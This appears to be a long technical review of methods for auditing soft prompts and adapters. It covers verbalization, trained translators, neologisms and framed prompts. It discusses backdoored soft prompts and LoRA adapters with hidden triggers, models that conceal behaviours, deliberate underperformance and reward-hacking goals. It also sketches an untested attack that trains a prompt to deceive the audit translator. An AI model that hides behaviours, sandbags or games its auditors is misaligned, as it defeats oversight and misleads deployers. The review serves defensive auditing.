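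*Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) proves that, with suitable fixed weights, a prefix on a single attention head can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. *Universal In-context Approximation* (Petrov, 2025) explains how this can be true alongside the earlier result, which it seems to contradict. Each prefix vector stores a location and the function's value there. An input attends most to the nearest locations, and the output is a weighted average of their values. The prefix acts as a lookup table, so the parts of the input never need to attend differently to each other.

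The table can be impractically long. The proof covers inputs on a sphere of dimension m, where m is at least 8, and its bound on the prefix length grows as (1/ε)^(10 + 14m + 4m²) for a permitted error ε. For m = 8, halving the error multiplies the bound by 2^378. Petrov notes that the bound may be loose, and that training on real data is unlikely to produce the weights the proof requires. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025), a survey, also notes that the proof doesn't show that training could find such prefixes.

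The newest result doesn't need special weights. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, prove that a one-layer attention network with random, untrained weights almost always has a soft prompt that approximates any given function from a broad class. They find the prompt by solving linear equations rather than by training. For functions that don't change too abruptly, their bounds imply that halving the error takes about four times as many vectors with two variables and about 64 times as many with ten. The vectors must also become longer as their number grows. The proof covers one layer and one input vector at a time, so it doesn't settle what prompts can do in a full language model.

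Experiments on small trained networks suggest that real prompts fall between these extremes. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained networks to predict flips of coins with random biases (*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, 2025). Six soft vectors then made a network predict a coin with a known bias optimally, which no sequence of six ordinary tokens could do. Soft prompts even turned untrained networks into good predictors. But no soft prompt could make the trained network predict optimally when the coin had one of two known biases, while changing the weights could.

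These limits do little to protect the deployer of a soft prompt. A large language model can already rank people unfairly, insult a customer or write insecure code, and a soft prompt only has to bring that behaviour out. The limits matter more when comparing soft prompts with LoRA, which can also add skills the model lacked.

### Trained caches

The trained key-value caches described earlier, which stand in for whole documents, show that a small add-on can hold a lot of usable content when its training rewards the model for using that content. Hardalov and colleagues compressed fictional patient records of about 11,700 tokens each by a factor of 100, to fewer than 120 positions. With the right cache loaded, the model answered 77.3% of questions about the records correctly, compared with 87.4% with the full text and 37.5% with neither. The same compression did not lower the score on technical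 support notes, but on financial reports full of tables the score fell from 66.8% to 23.0%.

Stored facts of this kind may show only when someone asks about them, and the deployer doesn't know which questions to ask. Testing one file at a time can also be misleading. When Hardalov and colleagues trained 20 caches separately, the model scored 73.6% with only the relevant cache loaded and 26.0% with all 20 loaded. Training the caches together almost eliminated this drop.

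Hardalov and colleagues warn that someone could use caches to distribute disinformation, harmful instructions or private data, and that sensitive content in a cache is hard to audit or remove. They add that it is unclear how much of this content anyone could extract. They advise applying the same content filters and access controls to caches as to the documents used to train them. A company that trains its own caches can follow this advice, but a deployer who receives only a finished cache has no documents to filter. If the supplier shares the documents, the deployer can check them and train a new cache.

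## Turning a soft prompt into a written description

Nearest-word reading gives one word per vector, and those words often have nothing to do with the task. Two newer methods use a language model to write a plain-language description, or verbalization, of a finished soft prompt. InSPEcT uses the unmodified base model, while a more recent method uses a copy of the base model trained as a translator. Both often identify the main task correctly, but their developers didn't test them on soft prompts with planted behaviour. An accurate description of the main task can also be the same whether or not the prompt contains a backdoor.

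### Copying the prompt's internal state into a second run

As a model processes its input, every layer produces a new internal vector for each position. Patchscopes, a 2024 technique, copies such vectors from one run of a model into another, where a written prompt encourages the model to put their content into words. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva adapted this technique to soft prompts in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (2025; earlier version posted October 2024) and named their version InSPEcT.

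For a soft prompt of n vectors, the procedure is:

1. Run the base model on the soft prompt and record the internal vector at each of the n positions at a chosen layer ℓ.
2. Write a second input, the target prompt. It lists a few task descriptions with their possible answers, such as "Identify the emotion expressed in this text: joy, sadness, anger, fear", and ends with the letter x repeated n times.
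3. Run the model on the target prompt, and at a chosen layer ℓ* replace the internal vectors of the n placeholders with the recorded ones.
4. Let the model continue the text, and read the result.

If the model processes the soft prompt as a kind of instruction, its continuation should follow the pattern of the examples, describing the task and naming its labels. For one 14-vector prompt trained to rate film reviews, the model wrote "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". The description can be any length because the model writes it freely and doesn't assign one word to each vector.

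The examples in the target prompt could supply the description's content as well as its format. To guard against this, Ramati and colleagues used eight example tasks that differed from the tasks they tested. They also tried a target prompt with no examples and one containing only meaningless Latin. With no examples, a soft prompt for sorting news produced a long list that began "World! Business! Technology! Entertainment! Sports!" The list includes all four of the task's real labels, so that information came from the soft prompt. The examples mainly made the format consistent enough to score automatically.

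### How accurate the descriptions are

Ramati and colleagues used the same five classification datasets as the experiments on disguised prompts, and three Llama models, with 7, 8 and 70 billion weights. For each task they trained 12 soft prompts, three from different random starting points at each of four lengths (7, 14, 28 and 56 vectors). They also saved copies during training, which let them compare weak prompts with strong ones. They left out the results for TREC, the dataset about types of answer, because both the prompts and their descriptions were poor.

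Ramati and colleagues scored each description in two ways. Class Rate is the fraction of the task's labels that appear in the description. ROUGE-1 measures how many words the description shares with a reference description, ignoring common words such as "the". They wrote 8 to 10 references for each task with ChatGPT's help and used the best match. A soft prompt's final scores are averages over three target prompts.

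The best descriptions contained every label and had ROUGE-1 scores of 0.8 to 0.9. Soft prompts that performed better on their task generally had better descriptions, and so did longer prompts. Ramati and colleagues suggest that length helps because each vector has to hold less information. On the Llama 3 models, however, the scores dipped slightly for the most accurate prompts, probably because some of them had only seven vectors.

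High word overlap can make a description look better than it is. Four graduate students rated 218 of the descriptions for accuracy on a scale from 1 to 4, and their ratings correlated at 0.66 with ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap. But of the 36 descriptions with the highest overlap, half got a 2 and only four got a 4.

Some descriptions also left out answers that the model regularly gave on ordinary inputs. On SST-5, where the model rates film reviews as terrible, bad, neutral, good or great, its accuracy with the soft prompts was only 50–60%. The descriptions of these prompts often listed just "good", "bad" and "neutral". With the prompts whose descriptions had only three labels, the model still rated 43.1% of the terrible reviews as "terrible", although Ramati and colleagues suggest that these prompts may not capture the full range of ratings.

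### Biased words and biased predictions

Ramati and colleagues also tested whether a description can reveal a fault that nobody planted. They used SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Certain words in SNLI tend to appear with certain answers, so a model can do well by reacting to those words without comparing the sentences.

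The researchers trained ten soft prompts of 14 vectors on SNLI and saved them throughout training. This time the target prompt was a question about which features the model uses to assign each label. They counted how often the outputs contained words from a published list of the five most misleading words for each label. Compared with untrained prompts, these words became more frequent early in training, while randomly chosen words and generally common words became less frequent.

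To find out whether the words reflected the model's behaviour, they computed a bias for each word:

bias = share of examples containing the word that get the associated answer − share for which that answer is correct.

Suppose the word is "outside" and the associated answer is that the first sentence implies the second. If this answer is correct for 65% of the examples containing "outside" and the model gives it for 70%, the bias is 5 percentage points. The bias was generally positive when biased words appeared in the output and centred on zero when they didn't. In a statistical test, the probability of a difference this large arising by chance was about 3 in 100 billion. That figure probably overstates the certainty, because many measurements came from the same ten prompts.

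This is the best evidence that a verbalization can help a deployer find an accidental bias. The firm with the résumé ranker could ask which features the ranking uses, and investigate if the answer included a nationality or a women's college. But the SNLI researchers had a list of suspicious words from earlier work, while the firm would have to decide for itself which words matter. The results are also averages, so a group centred on zero can include individual prompts biased towards a word their descriptions never contain.

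### Choosing the layers

The procedure doesn't specify which layers ℓ and ℓ* to use, and the choice greatly affects the output. Kongsomjit and colleagues tried InSPEcT on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 1,024 possible pairs of layers, and most pairs gave complete nonsense. Testing every pair took about 25 minutes per dataset on a powerful GPU.

An auditor also has to decide which of the 1,024 outputs to believe. Researchers can pick the pair whose output best matches the true task, but an auditor doesn't know what that task is. A deployer who picks the output closest to the supplier's description could easily find a match by chance.

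A sounder approach is to choose the layers using soft prompts whose tasks are known, then use the same layers on the supplier's file. Kongsomjit and colleagues chose layers this way, using 50 prompts from a large set of classification prompts. On new prompts from the same set, InSPEcT's outputs contained none of the correct labels. InSPEcT may work better with other models or kinds of prompt, but a deployer should first check that it works on prompts they trained themselves.

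### A trained translator

Kongsomjit and colleagues avoided the search for layers by training a model to do the translation. They started from a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model the soft prompts were made for, and trained a small LoRA adapter for it. The input is the soft prompt p, and the wanted output is a description d of its task. Training adjusts the translator T to minimise

loss(T) = average over pairs (p, d) of −log(probability that T gives to d when its input is p).

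This requires many soft prompts with known tasks. No such collection existed, so the researchers built two and trained a separate translator on each.

The first collection covers classification. A larger language model generated 5,500 sets of five related labels, such as star, comet, galaxy, planet and nebula, and 100 sentences for each label. The researchers trained a soft prompt on each set and used its list of labels as the description. In an early trial the labels within a set were unrelated, and the resulting translator did worse on real datasets.

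The second collection is more varied. It comes from Super-NaturalInstructions, a public set of language tasks such as translation, summarising and writing questions. After filtering, 539 tasks remained for training and 96 for testing. The description of each task was its original written instruction, and the researchers added ten paraphrases of each instruction to make up for the small number of tasks.

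The table compares the classification translator with InSPEcT. The share of labels found is the same measure as Class Rate, and F1 also penalises wrong or unnecessary words.

| Soft prompts tested | Labels found: translator | Labels found: InSPEcT | F1: translator | F1: InSPEcT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2: film reviews, 2 ratings | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SST-5: film reviews, 5 ratings | 100% | 60% | 0.71 | 0.40 |
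| Subj: subjective or objective | 100% | 100% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| AGNews: topic of a news item | 100% | 100% | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| TREC: type of answer | 83% | 16% | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| New synthetic datasets | 80% | 0% | 0.68 | 0.00 |

On AGNews, the translator's output contained all four correct labels, but also six other words, including "contracts", "deals" and "estate". A deployer who didn't already know the labels couldn't have picked them out.

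The general translator writes full instructions, which are harder to get right. On the 96 test tasks, its descriptions scored 0.238 on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words two texts share in the same order, while InSPEcT scored 0.143. On a separate measure of similarity in meaning, the translator scored 0.427 and InSPEcT 0.269. The translator is clearly better, but its typical description only loosely resembles the true one.

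Unlike InSPEcT, the classification translator often described weak prompts well. One soft prompt, meant to distinguish pity, empathy, compassion, mercy and sorrow, was right only 41% of the time, but the translator listed all five labels. Kongsomjit and colleagues suggest that such a prompt may contain the right instruction but the base model may be unable to carry it out. A correct description is therefore no evidence that the prompt performs well, and deployers still need to do ordinary testing.

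Building the collections and training the translator took about three days on one GPU. After that, translating a new prompt is quick. But the researchers expect the translator to work only for soft prompts made for the same base model, so someone would have to repeat the training for each additional base model.

### Fluent descriptions can be wrong

Kongsomjit and colleagues also tried the general translator on seven classification datasets outside its training collection. For SST-2, the output began with a correct description of the task: "Classify each movie review as 'positive' or 'negative' based on its content."

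For SST-5, the film reviews with five ratings, the translator produced an instruction to label a sentence "INVITATION" if it invites someone to join a group, "RETWEET" if it asks people to share a tweet, and "INFO" otherwise. This description of the soft prompt is entirely wrong, but it is as clear and specific as the correct one, and a reader with no other information would have no reason to doubt it. InSPEcT's failures are easier to notice because its output is often visibly broken. For the TREC prompt, for example, the output began with a fragment of a word and then gave the number 6 as a final answer.

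Some descriptions mix correct and invented details. For the Subj dataset, the translator gave the right labels, "subjective" and "objective", but described the texts, which are about films, as Amazon reviews of food. It also invented a rule that objective reviews include details such as price or weight. The labels probably came from the soft prompt, and the rest from the kinds of instruction the translator was trained on.

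Related methods have the same weakness. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, studied methods that put a model's internal vectors into words, including Patchscopes, the basis of InSPEcT. On questions about six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency, a model trained to read the internal vectors of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 64%, and Patchscopes scored 38%. Llama also scored 64% when given only the original text and the question, so the internal vectors added nothing that a reader of the text couldn't work out.

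In a second experiment, Li and colleagues used a describing model that contained facts that the examined model lacked. It often answered from its own knowledge, as if the answers had come from the vectors. The first result doesn't carry over directly to soft prompts, because a soft prompt has no original text for the describing model to recover. The second result does carry over, because a fluent model can fill the gaps with something plausible when the vectors provide too little information.

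A deployer can roughly estimate this risk by giving the translator random vectors and some soft prompts with known tasks. If random vectors also produce clear and specific instructions, the clarity of the supplier's description is not evidence that it is accurate. The prompts with known tasks show how often the translator's descriptions are right.

### Using the description as a prompt

A more objective check, already described for nearest words, is to run the description in place of the soft prompt and measure how well the model does the task.

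For each soft prompt from the 96 test tasks, Kongsomjit and colleagues had the translator write ten descriptions, tried each one on the task's training examples and kept the best. They then scored the model's answers on new examples by their word overlap with the correct answers. The soft prompts averaged 0.70 and the descriptions 0.22, or about 32% of the soft prompts' performance. InSPEcT's descriptions achieved 13%.

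The baseline was a generic prompt that asked only for the best prediction of the output. About 84% of the translator's descriptions did at least as well as this prompt, compared with 47% of InSPEcT's. The translator's descriptions also worked on GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, with no loss of performance, so they function as ordinary language rather than as strings that happen to affect one model.

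Even a perfect description might not do much better than 32%, so the figure doesn't necessarily mean that the descriptions miss two-thirds of what matters. On the training tasks, the original written instructions scored about 0.24, roughly a third of the soft prompts' average. The comparison is rough because the tasks are different, but it suggests that most of the gap comes from the difference between stating a task and training a prompt to do it. A trained prompt can also convey the exact format of the answers, the usual wording and any shortcuts in the data. The experiment doesn't show how much each of these contributes, and a hidden behaviour could be part of the same gap.

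Selecting the best of ten descriptions also raised the score. A single description from the translator averaged 0.18, or about 26% of the soft prompts' performance. In an audit, a deployer who keeps only the description that works best on the supplier's stated task might discard one that mentions something else the prompt does. Reading all ten and investigating any differences is safer.

Accurate descriptions can fail the test. Ramati and colleagues tried three good InSPEcT descriptions as prompts, although the method isn't meant for this. Accuracy fell from 90% with the soft prompt to 75% with the description on SST-2, from 96% to 62% on Subj, and from 95% to 8.4% on AGNews, where guessing among the four topics would give 25%. The AGNews description correctly indicated what the soft prompt was for, but it only listed the four topics plus "Entertainment", with no instruction to choose one.

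A description can also pass the test with little help from the soft prompt. In *Your Model Already Knows*, the work on finding objects in images, the model used the soft prompt to describe the objects in each training image, then condensed those descriptions into one written instruction. When tested without the soft prompt, this instruction scored 12.5 over 20 datasets, compared with 10.8 for the objects' names alone. But when the researchers repeated the whole procedure with no soft prompt at any stage, the resulting instruction scored 12.2. The soft prompt improved the instruction on ten datasets and made it worse on the other ten.

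Most of that instruction's value came from asking the model to look at the images carefully. Anyone who uses a description as a prompt should therefore run the same procedure without the soft prompt and compare the two scores. A fair control for the translator would be to select the best of ten descriptions of unrelated soft prompts in the same way.

The same work also shows that a description can lose information. The researchers moved the soft prompts, unchanged, to a newer model and compared them with their written descriptions. The soft prompts did better on 18 of the 20 datasets, even though they had been trained with a different model.

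### A true description can be incomplete

Suppose the résumé ranker's description reads "Rank the applicants by their qualifications and merits", and the model ranks résumés well when this sentence replaces the soft prompt. The firm has good evidence about the main task. But the sentence also accurately summarizes a ranker with the "hobbies" backdoor, so the firm can't tell from it whether its own ranker has the backdoor.

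The translator's training makes this problem worse. The training target is always the description of the task, whatever else the soft prompt does. If one soft prompt for a task were fair and another biased, both would have the same target, so the translator isn't trained to report the difference, even if it is easy to detect in the vectors.

Kongsomjit and colleagues acknowledge part of this limitation. Their translator learns what the task is but not how the soft prompt solves it, such as which features of the input the prompt relies on. They propose building new training tasks from known smaller steps and having the translator describe each step. This could help with the résumé ranker's bias, since the bias is part of how the prompt ranks people. A backdoor is a separate behaviour, so the training set would also need soft prompts with backdoors and descriptions that mention them.

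Testing the description as a prompt also wouldn't reveal that it omits a backdoor, because a normal test set doesn't contain the trigger. Even if one test input in 10,000 did, the omission could change the average score by at most 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would be hard to notice when the translator's descriptions already score 0.48 lower than the soft prompts.

An adaptive supplier, meaning a dishonest one who knows the audit method and trains against it, could also try to control the description. Kongsomjit and colleagues have released their translator, so the supplier could add its output to the training loss of the soft prompt:

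new loss(p) = loss(p) + γ × (−log(probability that T gives to a harmless description when its input is p)).

An attacker could train a prompt to deceive the translator, just as a prompt can be trained to project to chosen words under the nearest-word rule. No published work seems to have tested this attack. A deployer could make the attack harder by training a private translator, but a prompt that deceives the public translator might deceive the private one too.

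### Tests with planted behaviour

The published experiments with InSPEcT and the translator did not test prompts with planted behaviour. The SNLI experiment comes closest, but its biases came from the data and affected many ordinary inputs. The procedure for describing object-detection prompts has not been tested this way either. It is therefore unknown how often any of these methods would reveal a backdoor in a soft prompt or report one that isn't there.

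There is more evidence for LoRA adapters. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, made 4,760 small adapters, each with a hidden topic and a trigger. One made the model refer to professional basketball, but only if the user's message began with a code starting with 432. The researchers then trained a separate adapter that makes the modified model name its hidden topic when asked. They trained it on 4,660 of the small adapters and tested it on the other 100.

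A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic. The average was 4.76 on Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights. Asking the modified model without the second adapter gave 1.21, and 20 ordinary questions gave 1.38. The method also worked when the trigger was an invisible character, a type of trigger not used in training, with scores of 4.58 and 4.66. So a description can reveal a behaviour that normal testing would miss, at least when the method has been trained on similar examples.

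Finding the trigger was much harder. Goel and colleagues trained another version to report the trigger, a three-digit code, and it failed on all 100 test adapters for each of five base models. They suggest that the model can name the topic by producing something like the hidden behaviour, but to name the trigger it has to work backwards from the mechanism that detects it. A deployer who learned only the topic could still reject the adapter.

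The method also did worse on a kind of behaviour it had not been trained to report. An adapter trained to report hidden topics scored 1.25 on adapters that had learned a news story, while one trained to report news stories scored 4.22. The auditor would therefore need to know roughly what kind of behaviour to expect. All 100 test adapters had a hidden topic, so the main result doesn't show how often the method raises a false alarm on a harmless adapter, which a deployer would need to know.

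Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, greatly broadened the approach. Working mainly with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, they trained an adapter on hundreds of modified versions of the model, including some with backdoors, odd habits or harmful roles. They then tested it on 56 models that other researchers had given hidden behaviours and trained not to disclose them. The adapter produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56. An AI agent investigating with the adapter included the right behaviour among ten guesses 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool.

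Here too, the descriptions were incomplete. Nine other models answered harmful requests if these were written in a secret code. For seven of them, the method revealed at least once that the model would comply with harmful requests, but it never mentioned the code. Another model had learned 52 behaviours that all served a hidden goal of exploiting the flaws of an automated scoring system. The adapter revealed 16 of the behaviours but did not reveal the goal.

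False reports were also common. When Shenoy and colleagues looked for models that deliberately underperform, 33.0% of the answers from two such models described this behaviour, but so did 15.8% of the answers from models with other hidden faults. A single report is therefore a reason to run a specific test, and a deployer needs results from comparable models to judge whether the rate of reports is unusual.

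Neither group tested its method on soft prompts. A similar experiment on them would be fairly easy to run, because training the translator took only days in total and Yao and colleagues have already shown how to plant backdoors in soft prompts. Researchers could train a translator on a mixture of clean and backdoored prompts, paired with descriptions that include any hidden behaviour. They could then measure how often it finds kinds of backdoor it hasn't seen and how often it reports backdoors that aren't there.

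## Soft prompts trained so that the model can explain them

InSPEcT and the translator both start from a finished soft prompt, which the supplier trained only to do its task. A supplier could instead train the prompt so that the base model can also say in ordinary language what the prompt does. Small experiments since 2025 suggest that this works for simple behaviours, such as answering briefly or in Spanish. A deployer can therefore ask a cooperative supplier for such a prompt. Nobody seems to have tested whether a dishonest supplier could meet the same requirement with a false description.

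### Rewarding readable words

In *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to make prompts readable by adding readability to the training objective. They wanted prompts to be faithful, meaning that a prompt's nearest words capture what its vectors do, and scrutable, meaning that a person can understand those words. The disguised prompts described earlier were often scrutable but not faithful.

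As a measure of scrutability, Patel and colleagues used perplexity, which is low when a language model finds a text predictable. For a prompt of L words,

perplexity = exp(average over the L words of −log(probability of the word, given the words before it)).

If every word had a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50.

To guarantee faithfulness, the researchers searched for prompts made of real words instead of using free vectors. Prompts found by one search method, PEZ, scored 38% on yes/no questions, the same as no prompt, while a soft prompt scored 62%. RLPrompt, which trains a small network to choose words by trial and error, worked better. On film reviews, rewarding low perplexity as well as accuracy reduced accuracy from 81% to 71% for five-word prompts and from 78% to 69% for 15-word prompts.

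The prompts became no easier to understand. A five-word example changed from "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly" to "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely". A 15-word example turned into repetitions of "Site", "Manager" and "State", which are easy to predict but are unrelated to film reviews.

Patel and colleagues' results don't show how much performance a soft prompt would lose if it were made legible. The prompts in the film-review test consisted of real words, the base model was a small version of GPT-2, and the words became more predictable but no more meaningful as accuracy fell. Patel and colleagues themselves suggest that perplexity may be a poor substitute for scrutability. They call the result a fundamental trade-off between interpretability and performance, and Kongsomjit and colleagues cite it as a finding about soft prompts.

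### Teaching the model a new word

Later work doesn't constrain the vectors, so their nearest words need not make sense. It puts a vector where a word would go in a sentence and asks the model what the word means. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argued that people and models need new shared words, or neologisms, for concepts that only one side has. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested how well models can explain such words.

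A neologism is in effect a one-vector soft prompt inside a sentence. Hewitt and colleagues added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model, and ended each training question with "Give me a [new word] answer". They paired each question with one answer that showed the wanted behaviour and one ordinary answer. They trained only the new word's embedding, to make the first answer more likely than the second. The training data never described the behaviour, yet the model could often generate a description when asked. For a word trained on wrong answers, it generated a description of responses that showed "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

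An early, informal experiment gave a stranger result. The researchers trained a word on one-sentence answers and asked the model for ten synonyms. The model replied with a made-up claim that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and included "lack" in its list. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the work, reports that this first looked like a failure. The researchers then ended their questions with "Give me a lack answer", and the average answer shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same phrase reduced the median answer of Gemini-2.5-Flash, another Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that has a similar effect on the model but seems unrelated to a human reader.

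They check descriptions by using them as prompts, as in the tests already described, and score them by

share of gap closed = (score with the description − ordinary score) / (score of the training answers − ordinary score).

The training answers averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" closed (42.9 − 15.8) / (42.9 − 1.2) = 65% of the gap. A description can therefore score well on this test and still be useless to an auditor, who would not guess from "lack" that the vector shortens answers.

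To get longer descriptions, Hewitt and colleagues asked the model 12 questions about each word and had Gemini-2.5-Flash condense the replies into one instruction. A share above 100% means the effect was stronger than in the training answers.

| Trained behaviour | Starting word | Synonyms the model gave | Gap closed: new word | Gap closed: best synonym | Gap closed: long description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
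| Long answers | accurate | detailed, extensive, lengthy | 36% | 24% | 39% |
| Short answers | accurate | exact, precise, accurate | 105% | 58% | 110% |
| One-sentence answers | accurate | statement, declaration, record | 98% | 86% | 98% |
| Frequent use of "like" | single | solitary, lone, isolated | 103% | 5% | 32% |
| Flattery | single | unmatched, unrivaled, unique | 103% | 33% | 100% |
| Refusals | single | ineffective, unproductive, inefficient | 95% | 44% | 76% |
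| Wrong answers | single | small, tiny, little | 103% | 24% | 127% |

The long descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, close to the 92% for the new words themselves. The synonyms did much worse, and many resemble the starting word more than the trained behaviour. "Solitary" and "unique" are close to "single", and "exact" and "precise" are close to "accurate". These synonyms may be left over from the start of training, like the starting words that persist in nearest-word readings. Such a leftover can pass part of the test, since "accurate" alone closed 27% of the gap for short answers.

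Other results can't be explained this way. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) trained a word for child-friendly answers on Mistral 7B, starting from the word "general". The model gave the synonyms "childlike", "innocent", "uncomplicated" and "simple", which fit the behaviour and have little to do with "general". It also sometimes described the word with made-up words, such as "Poornessily".

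The highest score in the table, 127%, also needs careful interpretation. The training answers for the last word were factually wrong or fatally flawed. The long description was instead an instruction to give random words or strings of characters, cut answers short and make spelling mistakes. It scored so high because gibberish is also wrong. A deployer who believed the description would expect obvious failures and might miss a fluent false answer, which is much more dangerous.

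### Putting a soft prompt inside a sentence

An ordinary soft prompt doesn't take the place of a word in a sentence, and asking the model about it often fails. In *Your Model Already Knows*, the model usually described the trained vectors as their nearest text token, which was normally the space character they had started from. When the input also contained an image and a request to find objects, the model listed objects instead of explaining the vectors.

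*Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable*, published on Kamal Maher's personal website in April 2026, tests whether training inside a sentence solves this problem. The base model was again Gemma 3 4B, and each soft prompt had four vectors. Maher trained each soft prompt to reproduce the model's behaviour under a known text prompt, such as "Be concise", by reducing the KL divergence between the output probabilities under the two prompts. Because the right description was known in advance, Maher could compare the model's answers with it.

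Maher trained one soft prompt in the usual position, before the user's message. It closed 97% of the divergence, so it made the model behave almost exactly as the written instruction did. But when asked what the prompt meant, the model gave answers such as "Rewrite" and "You asked me to summarize your initial instruction in a concise way." For a prompt that made the model answer in Spanish, every description was in Spanish. The prompt affected all of the model's output, including its descriptions of the prompt.

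For the other version, the training program put the four vectors into the gap in a short sentence at each step, choosing from several frames, including "Be ___", "Act ___", "Please ___" and "You should ___". The vectors had to work in all the frames, so they couldn't depend on the wording of one. This version closed 99% of the divergence, and one of the model's descriptions was exactly "Be concise." For the Spanish target, the model now answered in English, "Please respond in Spanish."

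Maher also compared the prompts' internal effects using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal vectors down into a small number of active features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. At layer 17, the written instruction to be concise activated 532 features. The ordinary soft prompt shared only 5 of them, mostly detectors of noise and anomalies, while the framed prompt shared 36, including features for conciseness and short answers. For Spanish, the ordinary prompt shared 10 of 210 features and the framed prompt shared 27.

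The autoencoder also reconstructed the framed prompt's internal vectors much more accurately. Because the autoencoder had learned from ordinary text, this suggests that the frame moved the prompt closer to what the model normally processes. Bailey and colleagues had found soft prompts far from natural language in the embedding space, which may partly explain why models describe them badly. But even the framed prompt shared only 7% of the written instruction's features for conciseness and 13% for Spanish, so the two may still differ in ways that matter.

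### A behaviour with no written equivalent

"Be concise" is an easy target because a short text prompt already produces the behaviour. Maher's harder target was a persona that no written instruction defined. He created it by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal state, which turned its usual helpful answers into dense literary monologues.

The framed soft prompt was a worse match here than the ordinary one, closing 66% of the divergence compared with 76%. The model's descriptions included "Emulate J.G. Ballard", after the British novelist, and "Be a dark, brooding, and intensely self-aware narrator." Other descriptions were instructions to speak for "Iaeb Jagthos" and to be like a "Bijagalese windjammer", neither of which exists. An earlier summary, *Interpretable soft prompt tuning via self-verbalization* (2026), reports that no single description captured the whole behaviour.

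A deployer who read these descriptions would correctly expect a dramatic character, but would have to work out which details to ignore.

This small study, published on one researcher's site, covers one model and a few targets. Maher gives one figure for each condition, so the difference between 97% and 99% could be chance. He calls the evidence preliminary. He doesn't report running the persona descriptions as prompts. That test would show how much of the behaviour each description captured.

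### Soft prompts in place of the system prompt

A sentence frame may not be necessary. A soft prompt can instead go in the system prompt, the place chat models reserve for the operator's general instructions. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) trained soft prompts in this position and then asked the model to repeat its system prompt.

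Their training data came from a model with a written instruction to love a particular animal, such as cats. It produced only number sequences, which gave a reader no hint of the animal. In theory, such data can still identify the instruction. The average loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal those that generated the data, so with unlimited data, no other system prompt can predict the numbers better than the original.

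The researchers trained a soft prompt of 128 vectors to predict the numbers and had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct describe it one sentence at a time. At each step, they kept the sentences that best predicted the training data when used as a system prompt. The final description named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. With these descriptions as its system prompt, the model named that animal as its favourite 88% of the time, compared with 5% under its default prompt. Seven methods that searched directly for a text prompt never found one that named the animal.

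This matters for an audit because the description revealed a trait that nobody could have found by reading the training data. An honest supplier could train a soft prompt on such data and pass on the trait without knowing it. In a separate test on human-preference data, descriptions often revealed traits that the researchers had planted by selecting examples. Randomly selected data almost always produced generic descriptions, which suggests that false alarms are rare, at least for traits of this kind.

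However, the search needs the training data, which a deployer usually doesn't have. Without the search, the model often gave a generic system prompt or just repeated the question. Hu, Koyejo and Potts also warn that descriptions may include made-up details and may cover only the most prominent effects of the data. For example, one description of a prompt for excessive agreement with the user also mentioned being judgmental about carbohydrates.

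Models can describe some soft prompts and not others, and Hu, Koyejo and Potts say that this ability is not well understood. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* suggests that it may be weaker for behaviours less closely tied to particular words. A rule that ranks résumés by combining many small features would be an example.

### Legibility as a condition of supply

A deployer could require legibility by contract. The supplier would have to deliver a soft prompt that works in several sentence frames, or in place of the system prompt, and that the base model describes accurately when asked. The deployer needs only the file and the base model to check this. It can try frames the supplier didn't choose, ask the model about the prompt in many different ways, and run the answers as prompts. To check whether the supplier trained the prompt as claimed, the deployer would need training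 records.

Each claim in a description needs its own test. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) examined a tool that describes a model's internal vectors. The tool is judged by how well a second model can reconstruct the vectors from the description. Reconstruction worked well above chance even when it depended on as few as 2% of the description's specific claims. Testing a description by running it as a prompt has the same weakness, because one overall score doesn't show which sentences are true. If the résumé ranker's description mentioned work experience, the firm could change only the years of experience in a set of résumés and see whether the ranking changed as described.

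An honest supplier could use this check to catch mistakes before delivery. A supplier who expected the model to describe the prompt as "Rank by qualifications" but got "Prefer graduates of famous universities" would have good reason to recheck the training data. The check is less useful for a minor bias that the model leaves out of its description.

It is unknown how much performance framed prompts lose on real tasks. They matched their targets well when a two-word instruction would have done the same job, but in those cases the deployer could just use the instruction. Soft prompts are more valuable when they do better than any written instruction, and the persona experiment suggests that such prompts are harder to make legible.

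### Whether a dishonest supplier could comply

A dishonest supplier could meet the condition with a true but incomplete description, such as one that leaves out the résumé ranker's "hobbies" backdoor. The published training methods do not require a description to cover behaviour that appears only on rare inputs.

The supplier could also train the description by adding questions about the prompt to the training data, with answers that make it sound harmless. The cramming experiments suggest that a soft prompt has ample capacity to store such answers. Unexpected questions should make a scripted answer harder to maintain, but no one has measured by how much.

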